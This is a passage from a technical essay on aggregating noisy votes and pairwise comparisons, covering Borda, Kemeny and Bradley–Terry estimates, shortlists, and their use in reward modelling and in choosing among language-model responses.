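Procaccia and colleagues separate three aims that someone choosing k alternatives might have:

- a shortlist, meaning the set most likely to contain the best alternative (EteRNA's aim);
- a team, meaning the set most likely to be exactly the true top k, in any order, as when hiring k workers for identical jobs;
- an ordered list, meaning the one most likely to match the first k places of the true ranking, as on a page of search results.

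When k is 1, all three aims mean finding the most likely winner. When k equals m, a shortlist or a team contains every candidate, but the ordered list is the most likely ranking. The two estimates that disagree in Condorcet's example are therefore both special cases of the ordered list.

The best shortlist is easy to describe. Only one alternative can be the best, so the chance that a set $S$ contains it is just a sum,

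$$\Pr(\text{best} \in S \mid \text{votes}) \;=\; \sum_{a \in S} \Pr(a \text{ is best} \mid \text{votes}),$$

and we maximise it by keeping the k alternatives with the highest individual chances. For Condorcet's sixty voters at $p = 0.55$, a shortlist of b and c contains the best alternative 97% of the time. The most likely ranking, cba, has the same two at the top, so the disagreement between the methods has no effect here.

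The sum depends on counting only the best alternative as a success. In EteRNA, a design only has to be good enough, and several could be. Suppose two near-identical designs each have a 40% chance of being stable and always succeed or fail together, while an unrelated design has a 30% chance. Keeping both near-identical designs gives a 40% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of them with the weaker, unrelated design raises this to 58%.

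### The top of the most likely ranking can be a bad shortlist

Reversing all sixty of Condorcet's ballots gives an election where the methods agree on the winner but not on the shortlist. Now a beats b by 37 to 23 and c by 31 to 29, and b beats c by 31 to 29. The most likely ranking is abc at every $p$ above 1/2, so its top two are a and b. These are original calculations for the two sensible pairs:

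| | a and b | a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the best, $p = 0.55$ | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Is the true top two, $p = 0.55$ | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Contains the best, $p = 0.60$ | 88.0% | 99.7% |
| Is the true top two, $p = 0.60$ | 60.9% | 39.0% |

A second design is useful to the laboratory only if a is not the best. In that case, c is more likely than b to be the best, because c lost to a by two votes and b lost to a by fourteen. The most likely ranking puts b second because b narrowly beat c, but that result is weak evidence about which of them could be better than a.

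If voters are accurate enough, the top candidate in the most likely ranking is always the right choice for a single winner, but the top two may still be the wrong shortlist. In the reversed election, c is more likely than b to be best at every $p$, so a and c are always the right pair. Taking the ranking's top two instead matters less as accuracy rises, because a is then almost certain to be the best.

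At $p = 0.60$ the best shortlist also differs from the best team. The best shortlist includes c, although c has a 61% chance of being the worst of the three. Procaccia and colleagues point out that every member of a shortlist might be either the best or near the bottom. This doesn't hurt a laboratory, but it would hurt an employer hiring two workers.

The reversed election also exposes a gap in the proof by Procaccia and colleagues that finding the best shortlist is NP-hard. For shortlists of more than half the alternatives, they claim that if every vote is reversed, the best shortlist consists of the alternatives left off the original one. At $p = 0.60$ the original votes select c, so by their claim the best pair after the reversal would be a and b, but it is a and c. The theorem may still be true, but that part of it needs a different argument.

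### Why very noisy votes lead to Borda scores

When $p$ is close enough to 1/2, an alternative's chance of being best rises with its Borda score, so the best shortlist is the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores. Procaccia and colleagues were surprised to find that these k alternatives also make the best team.

To see why, take any ranking that puts the members of $S$ in the first k places. It agrees with every vote for a member over a non-member. The members' Borda scores count all of these votes, plus $n$ votes for each pair inside $S$, so the number of votes for members over non-members is

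$$\sum_{a \in S} B(a) \;-\; \frac{n\,k(k-1)}{2}.$$

The other votes are between two members or between two non-members. When $p$ is close to 1/2, only the average number of these votes that agree with the ranking matters, as in the case of one winner, and that average is the same for every set of size $k$. The best team is therefore the set with the largest sum of Borda scores.

In the reversed election, the Borda scores are 68 for a, 58 for c and 54 for b, so Borda's method keeps a and c. This pair is the best shortlist at every $p$ and the best team until $p$ reaches about 0.556.

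### From Borda to Kemeny, one place at a time

For an ordered list, the order of the members matters too. A ranking that starts with $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k$ agrees with every vote for a member of the list over anything below it. The Borda score of $a_i$ also includes votes for $a_i$ over members placed above it, and these contradict the list. Subtracting them gives the score of the list,

$$\text{score}(a_1,\dots,a_k) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} B(a_i) \;-\; \sum_{i<j} n(a_j,a_i),$$

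where $n(x,y)$ is the number of votes for x over y. The votes between alternatives outside the list again average out to the same number for every list of length k, so near $p = 1/2$ the most likely list is the one with the highest score.

With one place, nothing is subtracted and the score is the Borda score. With all $m$ places, the Borda scores add up to the total number of votes, and subtracting the contradicting votes leaves the agreeing ones, which is what the Kemeny rule maximises. Here are the scores for Condorcet's original sixty voters:

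| Places | Best list starting with b | Best list starting with c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b: 66 | c: 62 |
| 2 | bc: 66 + 62 − 31 = 97 | cb: 62 + 66 − 29 = 99 |
| 3 | bca: 180 − 83 = 97 | cba: 180 − 81 = 99 |

The choice changes from b to c when we ask for two places instead of one. With three alternatives, the first two places determine the third, so a list of two gives the full Kemeny ranking.

Young's larger example, with 100 voters and six alternatives, shows the intermediate steps. The best list of one is c, with a score of 289, the best list of two is bc, with 540, and the best list of three is abc, with 730. Longer lists add d, f and e in that order, ending at the Kemeny ranking. Each of the three strong alternatives therefore comes first at some list length. Alternative c has the highest Borda score, but in a list of two, putting c above b contradicts 68 votes, while putting b above c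 contradicts only 32. With three places, a's narrow majorities over b and c are enough to move it to the top.

These scores are guaranteed to find the most likely list only when voters are almost guessing, which can matter a lot for a shortlist. At $p = 0.6$, roughly the accuracy suggested by Young's votes, $a$ has a 68% chance of being best and $b$ has almost all the rest. Borda's shortlist of two is $c$ and $a$, which contains the best alternative only 68% of the time, while the top two of the Kemeny ranking, $a$ and $b$, almost certainly contain it.

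Procaccia and colleagues defend their focus on very noisy votes by arguing that, with less noise, any reasonable method finds the true ranking from fairly little data. Young's example is an exception even with a hundred voters, though its uneven tallies don't fit the noise model well.

For a fixed small k, a computer can score every possible list in reasonable time. Procaccia and colleagues suggest this method for search engines, since people seldom look past the first 50 or so results. But a thousand pages can fill 50 ordered places in more than $10^{149}$ ways, which is too many to check, so a search engine would need an approximation.

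### Simulated sets and lists

Procaccia and colleagues also tested shortlists of up to five in the simulations that favoured Borda's rule for a single winner. With ten alternatives and ten voters at $p = 0.55$, the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores included the best alternative more often than the top k of the Kemeny ranking or of any other rule tested, and almost as often as the estimated optimum. Borda's rule was also the best at identifying the exact top k. For ordered lists, the list score did better than both Borda's order and the start of the Kemeny ranking.

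The reversed election suggests part of the reason the top k of the most likely ranking did worse. The most likely ranking can place an alternative second because it narrowly beat the third, although the third has a much better chance of being best. With ten alternatives and so few votes, many other rankings also fit nearly as well as the most likely one, and choosing its first k places ignores them all. Random tie-breaking probably hurts here too, as it does with a single winner, since ten voters split 5–5 between two neighbours in the true ranking about 23% of the time at $p = 0.55$.

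### When voters only approve their favourites

Each EteRNA player approves up to eight designs instead of ranking them, and the laboratory makes the designs with the most approvals. Procaccia and colleagues instead recommended Borda scores calculated from partial rankings or pairwise comparisons. Three years later, two of them examined whether counting approvals is the best way to use approval ballots.

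In *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, Procaccia and Shah (2015) assume that each voter has a full ranking in mind, drawn from the Mallows model, and approves its top k alternatives. They prove that the most approved alternative is then the most likely winner at every level of noise.

The swapping argument that fails for full Mallows rankings works for approval ballots. A ballot favours a over b only if it approves a and not b, so a's margin over b is a's approvals minus b's. If a has more approvals but a ranking places b above a, with $j$ alternatives between them, swapping a and b gains that margin $j+1$ times, once for the pair itself and once for each alternative in between. So with these ballots the most likely winner also heads the most likely ranking, apart from ties, and the k most approved alternatives are the best shortlist.

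This is consistent with the advice to use Borda scores, because an approval ballot leaves out how a player would order the approved designs, and no method of counting can recover that. The proof also assumes that every player has considered every design. Procaccia and colleagues note that in practice, designs that get early votes become more visible and therefore collect more votes, so an approval count partly measures when a design was posted.

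That proof relies on the Kendall tau distance. Procaccia and Shah found that approval counts can miss useful information under four other distances between rankings. Suppose five voters approve {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Then a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of the four distances b and c are more likely than a to be best, because it matters which alternatives a voter approves together. This extra information usually only breaks ties. When noise is very high, the most likely winner is always among the most approved alternatives under all four distances. When noise is very low, the same is true for all but the distance that measures how far the most misplaced alternative has moved.

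Procaccia and Shah also tested real votes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, had ranked four images by number of dots, or four states of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 groups of about twenty votes at each level. They treated each worker's top two as approvals and used 90% of the groups to learn how often people approve each pair of positions in the true ranking. A rule that used these frequencies to find the most likely winner was generally more accurate than counting approvals, but by at most 4.5%, which is a small gain given how much training data with known answers the rule needs.

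### RoboVote

RoboVote, a free voting website launched in November 2016, was meant to bring these methods to the public. It treats questions with a right answer, such as which company will earn the most next quarter, differently from matters of taste, such as where to go for pizza. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked on the site, write in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* that for questions with a right answer, RoboVote selects the alternative most likely to be best, or the set most likely to contain it.

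RoboVote's method for matters of taste is based on the assumption that each voter privately assigns a value to every alternative, and values a set as much as her favourite member of it. Given the rankings, RoboVote chooses the set that limits how much total value the group could be missing. It can't simply pick the k best individual alternatives, because two restaurants that please the same people are together worth little more than one.

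Other accounts of the site don't match the 2017 article's description in terms of likelihood. Spice (2016), in *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods*, the university's launch announcement, says that for questions with a right answer the algorithms make no assumptions about the structure of voters' errors. The abstract of a National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on Grantome, says that the algorithms are designed to handle worst-case noise. Without a noise model, no alternative is "most likely" to be best. An earlier conference version of *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, written when the launch was still planned for May 2016, already described the site this way, so the 2017 article may have kept an outdated passage.

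The accounts also differ on rankings. Spice describes the result for questions of taste as a ranked list, while the abstract on Grantome says the method for those questions doesn't extend to rankings.

The worst-case approach replaces the noise model with a limit on the voters' average error. Suppose half the voters rank four alternatives abcd and the other half bacd, and we know that voters get at most half a pair wrong on average. Then the true ranking must be either abcd or bacd, but we can't tell which from the votes. If we can keep only one alternative, we can't be sure of having the best, but a shortlist of a and b is certain to contain it.

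## Does the difference arise under the Bradley–Terry model?

The noise models so far take the truth to be an order, a tournament or a winner. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit most reward models, instead gives each alternative a numerical strength. If a has strength $\beta_a$ and b has strength $\beta_b$, then

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) \;=\; \frac{e^{\beta_a}}{e^{\beta_a}+e^{\beta_b}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_a-\beta_b)}}.$$

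Only differences in strength matter, so we can shift all the strengths so that they sum to zero. A difference of 0 means that each alternative wins half the time, and a difference of 1 means that the stronger one wins 73% of the time. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### Matching the number of wins

Let $w_a$ be the number of comparisons that a won, which is its Borda score, and let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between a and b. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

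$$\ell(\beta) \;=\; \sum_a w_a \beta_a \;-\; \sum_{a<b} n_{ab} \ln\!\left(e^{\beta_a}+e^{\beta_b}\right).$$

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives an equivalent formula and a simple iterative method for maximising it. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, so

$$w_a \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} n_{ab}\,\Pr(a \text{ beats } b).$$

The right-hand side is a's expected number of wins under the fitted model. Fitting the model therefore means finding strengths at which every alternative's expected wins equal its actual wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, call this the retrodictive criterion. They quote the argument in its defence that it would be strange to claim from the results alone that a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that a small number of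 results can be biased.

If voters compare every pair equally often, the fitted strengths rank the alternatives by their Borda scores. When alternative a has a higher fitted strength than b, the model implies that a is more likely than b to beat any third alternative, and more likely than not to beat b. So a has more expected wins than b, and since expected and actual wins are equal, a must have won more comparisons.

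This is true at every noise level, whereas under the ranking model the Borda winner was guaranteed to be the most likely winner only when voters were almost guessing.

### The sixty voters again

Condorcet's sixty voters gave b 66 wins, c 62 and a 52. The fitted strengths are 0.13 for b, 0.04 for c and −0.18 for a, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is bca. The Mallows model and the model with independent pairwise judgements both give cba from the same tallies. Here are the votes and the fitted model's predictions:

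| Pair | Actual votes out of 60 | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | 37 | 34.7 |
| c over a | 31 | 33.3 |
| b over c | 29 | 31.3 |

The model predicts that b beats c about 52% of the time, although c won their direct comparisons 31 to 29. The prediction favors b because b did much better than c against a.

All three predictions are wrong by the same amount, about 2.3 votes, and the errors form a cycle: b did better than predicted against a, a did better against c, and c did better against b. This has to happen with three alternatives, because each alternative's errors must cancel for its predicted total to match its actual total.

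The model treats such a circular pattern as noise. If two votes move from b to a, two from a to c and two from c to b in the pairwise comparisons, the tallies become 35–25 for b over a, 33–27 for c over a and 31–29 for b over c. Every win total stays the same, so the fitted strengths do too. But b is now the Condorcet winner, and the Kemeny ranking changes from cba to bca. Hamilton and colleagues use the same kind of exchange to explain Bühlmann and Huber's result that the model must be Bradley–Terry if strengths determine independent win probabilities and the win totals contain all the information about those strengths.

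The votes are only weak evidence about which model is better here. They are about 1.3 times as probable under the fitted Bradley–Terry model as under the ranking cba with $p = 0.55$, and if the Bradley–Terry model were true, errors as large as those in the table would occur more than a quarter of the time. Unlike the ranking model with a single $p$, Bradley–Terry makes voters more accurate when the strengths are further apart. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's variable accuracy had a similar effect on this election, moving b to the top of the most likely ranking when voters were noisy enough.

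### Why the fitted model has only one winner

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each alternative one estimated strength. The alternative with the largest strength is the estimated best, and sorting by strength gives the estimated ranking, so the estimated best is always first in the ranking. In the ranking model, the difference appeared when we added up the probabilities of all the rankings that start with the same alternative, but we don't need that sum to find the largest fitted strength.

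The same is true of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. Write $\gamma_a$ for $e^{\beta_a}$. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to $\gamma$, then a second choice from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. The probability of the ballot abc is

$$\frac{\gamma_a}{\gamma_a+\gamma_b+\gamma_c}\cdot\frac{\gamma_b}{\gamma_b+\gamma_c}.$$

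The alternative with the largest $\gamma$ is the most likely first choice on a new ballot, and it is also ranked first on the most probable ballot. With only two alternatives, the model is Bradley–Terry.

However, a Plackett–Luce fit need not follow Borda scores, because it uses more than the pairwise tallies. If the sixty ballots are 31 cba, 23 abc and 6 bac, the fitted chances of being a voter's first choice are 44% for b, 31% for c and 25% for a. The other set of ballots with the same pairwise tallies, 23 acb, 23 bca, 8 cba and 6 bac, gives 40% for c, 36% for b and 25% for a, so the winner changes from b to c. The first fit is also plainly poor, since only six of the sixty voters put b first. The absence of last-place votes raises its estimate for b.

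### Keeping the uncertainty

To compare fairly with the most likely winner, we need to keep the uncertainty about strengths. We could start with a prior over strengths and compute the probability that each alternative is the strongest. The gap still doesn't appear if every pair is compared the same number of times and the prior treats all alternatives alike.

The reason is visible in the log-likelihood. When all the $n_{ab}$ are equal, the second sum stays the same if two alternatives exchange strengths, so only the term $\sum w_a\beta_a$ changes. Suppose a has more wins than b, and take any set of strengths in which a is stronger. Exchanging the two strengths makes the votes less likely by a factor of

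$$e^{(w_a-w_b)(\beta_a-\beta_b)}.$$

For every possible set of true strengths in which b is best, swapping the strengths of a and b therefore gives a more probable set in which a is best. Likewise, any order with b ahead of a becomes more probable when the two are swapped. The alternative with the most wins therefore has the highest expected strength, is most likely to be best, and comes first in the most likely order. This swapping argument failed under the Mallows model.

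For the sixty voters, a normal approximation with a flat prior puts the probability of being the strongest at 65% for b, 32% for c and 3% for a. The most likely order is bca, with a probability of 53%.

A classical theorem reaches a similar conclusion without a prior. Under Bradley–Terry with balanced comparisons, no method that treats the alternatives alike has a smaller expected loss than ranking by number of wins, whatever the true strengths are. This holds for any loss function that, roughly, never decreases when a weaker alternative is placed above a stronger one. *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking in Tournaments* (Bühlmann and Huber, 1963) covers contests without draws, and a companion result from the same year allows draws and measured differences. A method that treats the alternatives alike has the same expected loss whichever alternative has which strength, so we can assume the strengths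 were assigned at random and apply the exchange argument above.

Counting wins can also be justified without the Bradley–Terry model. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that it finds the top k items with a number of comparisons within a constant factor of the minimum, and they place no conditions on the pairwise probabilities. They call the method Copeland counting, but it counts individual comparisons won, as the Borda score does, whereas Copeland's rule counts majorities. Since they don't assume that each item has a strength, they define the top items as those most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival. If Condorcet's tallies were the exact probabilities, b would be best by that definition even though c beats it.

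### When some pairs have more comparisons

When some pairs are compared more often than others, the Bradley–Terry model can rank items differently than their win counts do. Suppose d beats e by 40 to 20, e beats f by 240 to 60, and d and f never meet. Then e has more wins than d and a higher win rate (72% against 67%), but the model puts d first because most of e's wins came against a weak opponent. This correction for opponent strength is a good reason to use the model when comparisons are uneven.

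The correction assumes that a single strength per alternative describes every contest. Extra comparisons between some pairs only add precision if this is true, but can change the answer if it isn't. If Condorcet's voters had compared b and c exactly three times as often as the other pairs, with c still winning 31 out of every 60, b and c would have equal fitted strengths. With more comparisons between b and c at the same rate, c would rank first. The proportion of voters preferring each alternative within a pair would not have changed, so the order of b and c depends on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

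Csato (2016) proves that when comparisons may be incomplete, no ranking method can guarantee both of two attractive requirements. The first is that matches between other players shouldn't affect the relative ranking of two players. The second, called self-consistency, is roughly that a player with results at least as good, against opponents at least as strong, shouldn't rank lower. The requirements conflict because judging an opponent's strength usually requires looking at their matches with others, which the first requirement doesn't allow.

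Uneven comparisons also bring back the gap between a winner and a ranking. Suppose x beats y by 101 to 100 and beats z by 10 to 9, while y and z never meet. If every chance of beating x is equally plausible beforehand, an original calculation gives three different answers:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected strength relative to x | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chance of being best | 31% | 32% | 37% |
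| Most likely order that starts with it | xyz, 26% | yxz, 28% | zxy, 22% |

Alternative x has both the highest expected strength and the highest fitted strength. But z is the most likely to be best. It has been compared only 19 times and is a long shot like those in the ten-response example, so it is also last with a probability of 53%. The most likely order is yxz, which requires y to be better than x and z to be worse than x. The order xyz requires z to be worse than y, which is harder to satisfy when y is itself below x.

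The differences in this example are small, and someone who had to choose might not care which alternative they got. But the differences come from an ordinary set of results, and they cannot occur when the comparisons are balanced.

In a more lopsided example, Hunter fitted the Plackett–Luce model to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, after removing four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered and so had no finite estimated strength. P. Jones, who raced once and came fourth, has the highest strength in his table, 4.15. M. Martin, who raced 36 times and finished about twelfth on average, has 2.08. The standard errors are 1.57 for Jones and 1.05 for Martin, and much of both comes from measuring every strength relative to a driver who also raced only once. One good race is weak evidence that Jones was the strongest driver of the season. Shrinkage, as in the medical example,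 would pull his estimate down much further than Martin's.

### Voters who disagree rather than err

The win-matching argument doesn't depend on why people voted as they did, so it also holds if no one made a mistake and the annotators simply wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this to describe what a reward model learns when its input lacks something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information hidden context, which could be the annotator's identity or whether the instructions were to prefer the helpful response or the harmless one.

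They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model then orders responses by their Borda count, which they define as the average probability of being preferred to the other responses. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any value to any response. They also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution.

Borda count can differ from average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users come from high-income families who would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose that information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not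 by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But if the hidden variation has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, the learned order matches the order of average benefit.

They also show that the learned order can be wrong by this standard even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average benefit on every pair. This can happen with Condorcet's voters. If the 31 who rank c first care far more about the outcome than the others do, average benefit can follow the order cba. A majority also agrees with that order on each of the three pairs, but the fitted model still ranks b first.

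In these cases, as in any vote on a matter of taste, the same calculation is a way to settle a conflict between people, and b is not "most likely to be best". Borda's known weaknesses as a voting rule then apply, including the incentive for voters to misreport their preferences.

Several later works restate the theorem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) replicates the proof and proposes choosing responses by a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other lottery beats by a majority on average. For the sixty voters, this lottery would always choose c. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves the result directly from the win-matching condition. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) applies it to leaderboards that rank AI models by pairwise votes. It warns that the proof requires equal numbers of matchups and that the conclusion may fail without them.

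If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, uniformly or not, the fitted order follows each response's average chance of beating a response from that source. The order therefore depends on which responses the source tends to produce. In Young's election with 100 voters, adding the weak alternatives moves first place from b to c, as it did with Borda scores. A developer who collects comparisons against many poor responses could get a similar reversal.

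Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each response by a low point in its distribution, so that disagreement counts against it, cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions of the proposed model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary model.

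These distributions describe disagreement and would stay wide even with unlimited data, whereas the uncertainty about z came from having few comparisons and would shrink with more. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses the uncertainty from limited data with a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry that also estimates each rater's reliability. When raters have different weights, raw win totals no longer determine the fit.

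### What a neural reward model changes

The plain Bradley–Terry model would be useless for most training data if it gave each response its own strength. In the dataset just described, each conversation has two responses and one label, so each response has either won or lost its only comparison. The estimated strengths would diverge to plus infinity for the winner and minus infinity for the loser. The same problem arose with Hunter's four last-placed drivers.

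A reward model avoids this by calculating the score from the text, so that responses with similar features get similar scores. The win-matching condition then applies to features. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, one of which is whether the response contains a numbered list. At the maximum of the likelihood, responses with a list win as many comparisons against responses without one as the model predicts, but the wins of an individual response need not match its prediction. The final layer of a neural reward model is usually such a weighted sum. The same condition therefore holds for each input to that layer if training reaches the maximum, and roughly holds if training stops early.

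Sharing strengths in this way can make the model's ranking differ from the Borda ranking. Suppose the only feature is length, with a the shortest of Condorcet's alternatives, b one unit longer and c two units longer. The best fit adds 0.11 to the score for each unit of length, so c gets the highest score, although b has the most wins. The model cannot give the middle length the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the Borda result as a limit that is reached with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward function, but obscured in practice by sparse data and a restricted function. If a language model is then trained on the scores, how much more often it produces a response depends on both the response's score and how likely the original model was to produce it.

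An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so its top response is unambiguous, as in any Bradley–Terry fit. But some scores are based on far more relevant comparisons than others, because some responses resemble thousands of training examples and others resemble almost none. Two responses with the same score can differ in this respect as much as y and z do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more general model in which a response's quality is a probability distribution, with Bradley–Terry as a special case. Under this model, one again has to choose between the response with the highest expected quality and the one most likely to be best.

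## How should one response be picked from noisy pairwise judgements?

Suppose a language model has written 16 responses to one prompt and we want to keep one. A judge, a person or another language model, reads two responses at a time and picks the one that seems better. The simplest rule is to keep the response with the most wins. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths gives the same winner if every pair is compared the same number of times. The Kemeny rule finds the order that agrees with the most judgements and keeps the first response in it. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, study how to find that order. A knockout pairs the responses, eliminates the losers and repeats until one is left, so it skips most of the possible comparisons.

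These rules can disagree on the same votes. For Condorcet's sixty voters, counting wins selects b, and the Kemeny rule selects c. A knockout decided by those tallies also selects c, because c beats both others. In Young's example of thirteen voters, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A knockout among three alternatives sends one straight to the final. In Young's example that one always wins, so the result depends on the draw.

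With 16 responses, a computer can also find the most likely winner exactly, given a value for $p$. This method is the natural choice if the judge is equally accurate on every pair. If the judge is more accurate when the responses differ more in quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model, counting wins is better justified.

### When some responses get more comparisons

Judges are expensive, so developers often skip some pairs, and responses then get different numbers of comparisons. As mentioned earlier, the most likely winner under the ranking model with very noisy judgements is then the response with the largest sum of margins, which equals its wins minus its losses. The derivation is original, but it follows the one for the Borda score. Let $w_a$ and $l_a$ be a's wins and losses, and let $M$ be the total number of comparisons. Every ranking that starts with a agrees with all $w_a$ wins. Averaged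 over the orders of the other responses, it also agrees with half of the $M - w_a - l_a$ comparisons that don't involve a. With $r = 1+\delta$ and $m$ responses, the weight of a is therefore

$$W(a) \;=\; (m-1)!\left[\,1+\frac{\delta}{2}\,\bigl(M+w_a-l_a\bigr)\right]+O(\delta^2).$$

Only $w_a - l_a$ depends on a, so a win and a loss cancel out.

But more comparisons still help a response that wins more than half of them. Suppose a wins 12 of 20 comparisons and b wins all 3 of its own, against similar opponents. The rule selects a, because its wins exceed its losses by 4 and b's by only 3. This choice is right if every judgement is barely better than a guess, because b's perfect record is then mostly luck. It is probably wrong if responses differ in how often they win. If each response's chance of beating a typical opponent was equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0 to 1, there is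 an 86% chance that b's is higher.

Using the win rate instead creates the opposite problem, since a response that wins its only comparison gets 100%. The best remedy is to give every response the same number of comparisons against similar opponents. If that is impossible, one can fit Bradley–Terry strengths with a prior that pulls the estimates for rarely compared responses towards the average.

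*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a win rate but requires a minimum number of comparisons for each response. The judge rates both responses from 1 to 10, and a win counts for more when the gap in ratings is larger. Once every response has met the minimum, the remaining comparisons go to pairs with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. The method improved accuracy by up to 10% over having the same model rate each response alone.

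A sequential scan distributes comparisons especially unevenly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes one that shuffles the responses, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next response in line. This takes only one fewer comparison than there are responses. Suppose the first of twelve responses beats the next ten and then loses to the last. The scan returns the last response, which has won only one comparison. At $p = 0.8$, however, the first response has a 52% chance of being best and the last has 25%.

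### How many comparisons does it take?

With 16 responses, comparing every pair once takes 120 judgements, while a knockout tournament takes 15. If each judgement involving the best response is right with probability 0.8, that response wins all four rounds with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. Deciding each match by the majority of three independent votes takes 45 judgements and raises the probability that the best response wins a match to 89.6%, and the tournament to 64%.

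A fourth vote leaves match accuracy at 89.6% if a coin flip breaks ties. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses four votes per match and gives every 2–2 tie to the second response. At the same accuracy per vote, the better response then wins 82% of its matches when listed first and 97% when listed second. An even number of votes makes sense if the responses are shown in the opposite order for half of them.

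Here are the chances of picking the best of 16 responses if judgements are independent and 80% accurate on every pair. These are original calculations, and the last figure is approximate because its calculation treats the responses' scores as independent.

| Method | Judgements | Chance of selecting the best |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential scan | 15 | 24% |
| Knockout, one vote per match | 15 | 41% |
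| Knockout, 1, 3, 5 and 7 votes in successive rounds | 37 | 65% |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 45 | 64% |
| Knockout, seven votes per match | 105 | 87% |
| Every pair once, most wins | 120 | about 44% |

Counting wins works badly here. The best response wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average and the second-best wins 11.4, but chance moves each total by about 1.5. Most judgements go to responses that have little chance of being best. With one judgement per pair, no method could pick the best response more than 80% of the time, because only the direct comparison between the top two can show which is better.

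This comparison depends heavily on assuming constant accuracy. It also requires repeated votes on a pair to be independent, which is rarely true of votes from language models.

The version with more votes in later rounds comes from Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*. Later rounds have fewer matches, so extra votes there add few comparisons. Feige and colleagues prove that finding the best of $N$ items with failure probability $Q$ takes on the order of $N\log(1/Q)$ comparisons, whereas sorting them takes on the order of $N\log(N/Q)$. Both results assume that errors are independent and that accuracy exceeds 1/2 by a fixed amount.

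Sorting takes more comparisons than selection because a mistake anywhere in the order counts as a failure. There are $N-1$ pairs of neighbours to get right, so to keep the overall failure rate at $Q$, each pair needs an error rate of about $Q/N$. To find the best item, we only need to be right about that item's matches. If we ignore constant factors, which can be large, sorting at a 1% failure rate takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons as selection for 16 items and 2.5 times as many for 1,000.

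Feige and colleagues' assumption fails when two responses are nearly equal in quality, because the judge's accuracy on them is close to 1/2. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) handle this by accepting a near-best item, one that the true best would beat with probability at most $1/2+\varepsilon$. A near-best draft is good enough for a cover letter. Their knockout tournament finds such an item with failure probability $\delta$ using on the order of $(N/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of $(N\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to produce a similarly approximate ranking with $\delta = 1/N$.

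The guarantee requires two conditions to hold whenever a is better than b and b is better than c. First, a must beat c at least as reliably as a beats b and as b beats c. Second, a's advantage over c, measured as its chance of winning minus 1/2, must be no larger than the sum of a's advantage over b and b's advantage over c. Without any such conditions, finding the best response and ranking all of them can each take on the order of $N^2$ comparisons.

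The Mallows model seems to satisfy the second condition, although Falahatgar and colleagues say that it does not. In the earlier example, Mallows voters ordered neighbours correctly 60% of the time and alternatives two places apart about 66% of the time, which is below the 70% that the condition allows. The standard formula for these probabilities also satisfies the condition at larger distances.

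### When several responses are correct

Many tasks have a correct answer that several responses reach, so a knockout can succeed even if it eliminates some of them early. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse this case. If a response is correct with probability $q$ before a round, and the judge picks a correct response over an incorrect one with probability $p$, the winner of a match is correct with probability

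$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,p \;=\; q+(2p-1)(q-q^2).$$

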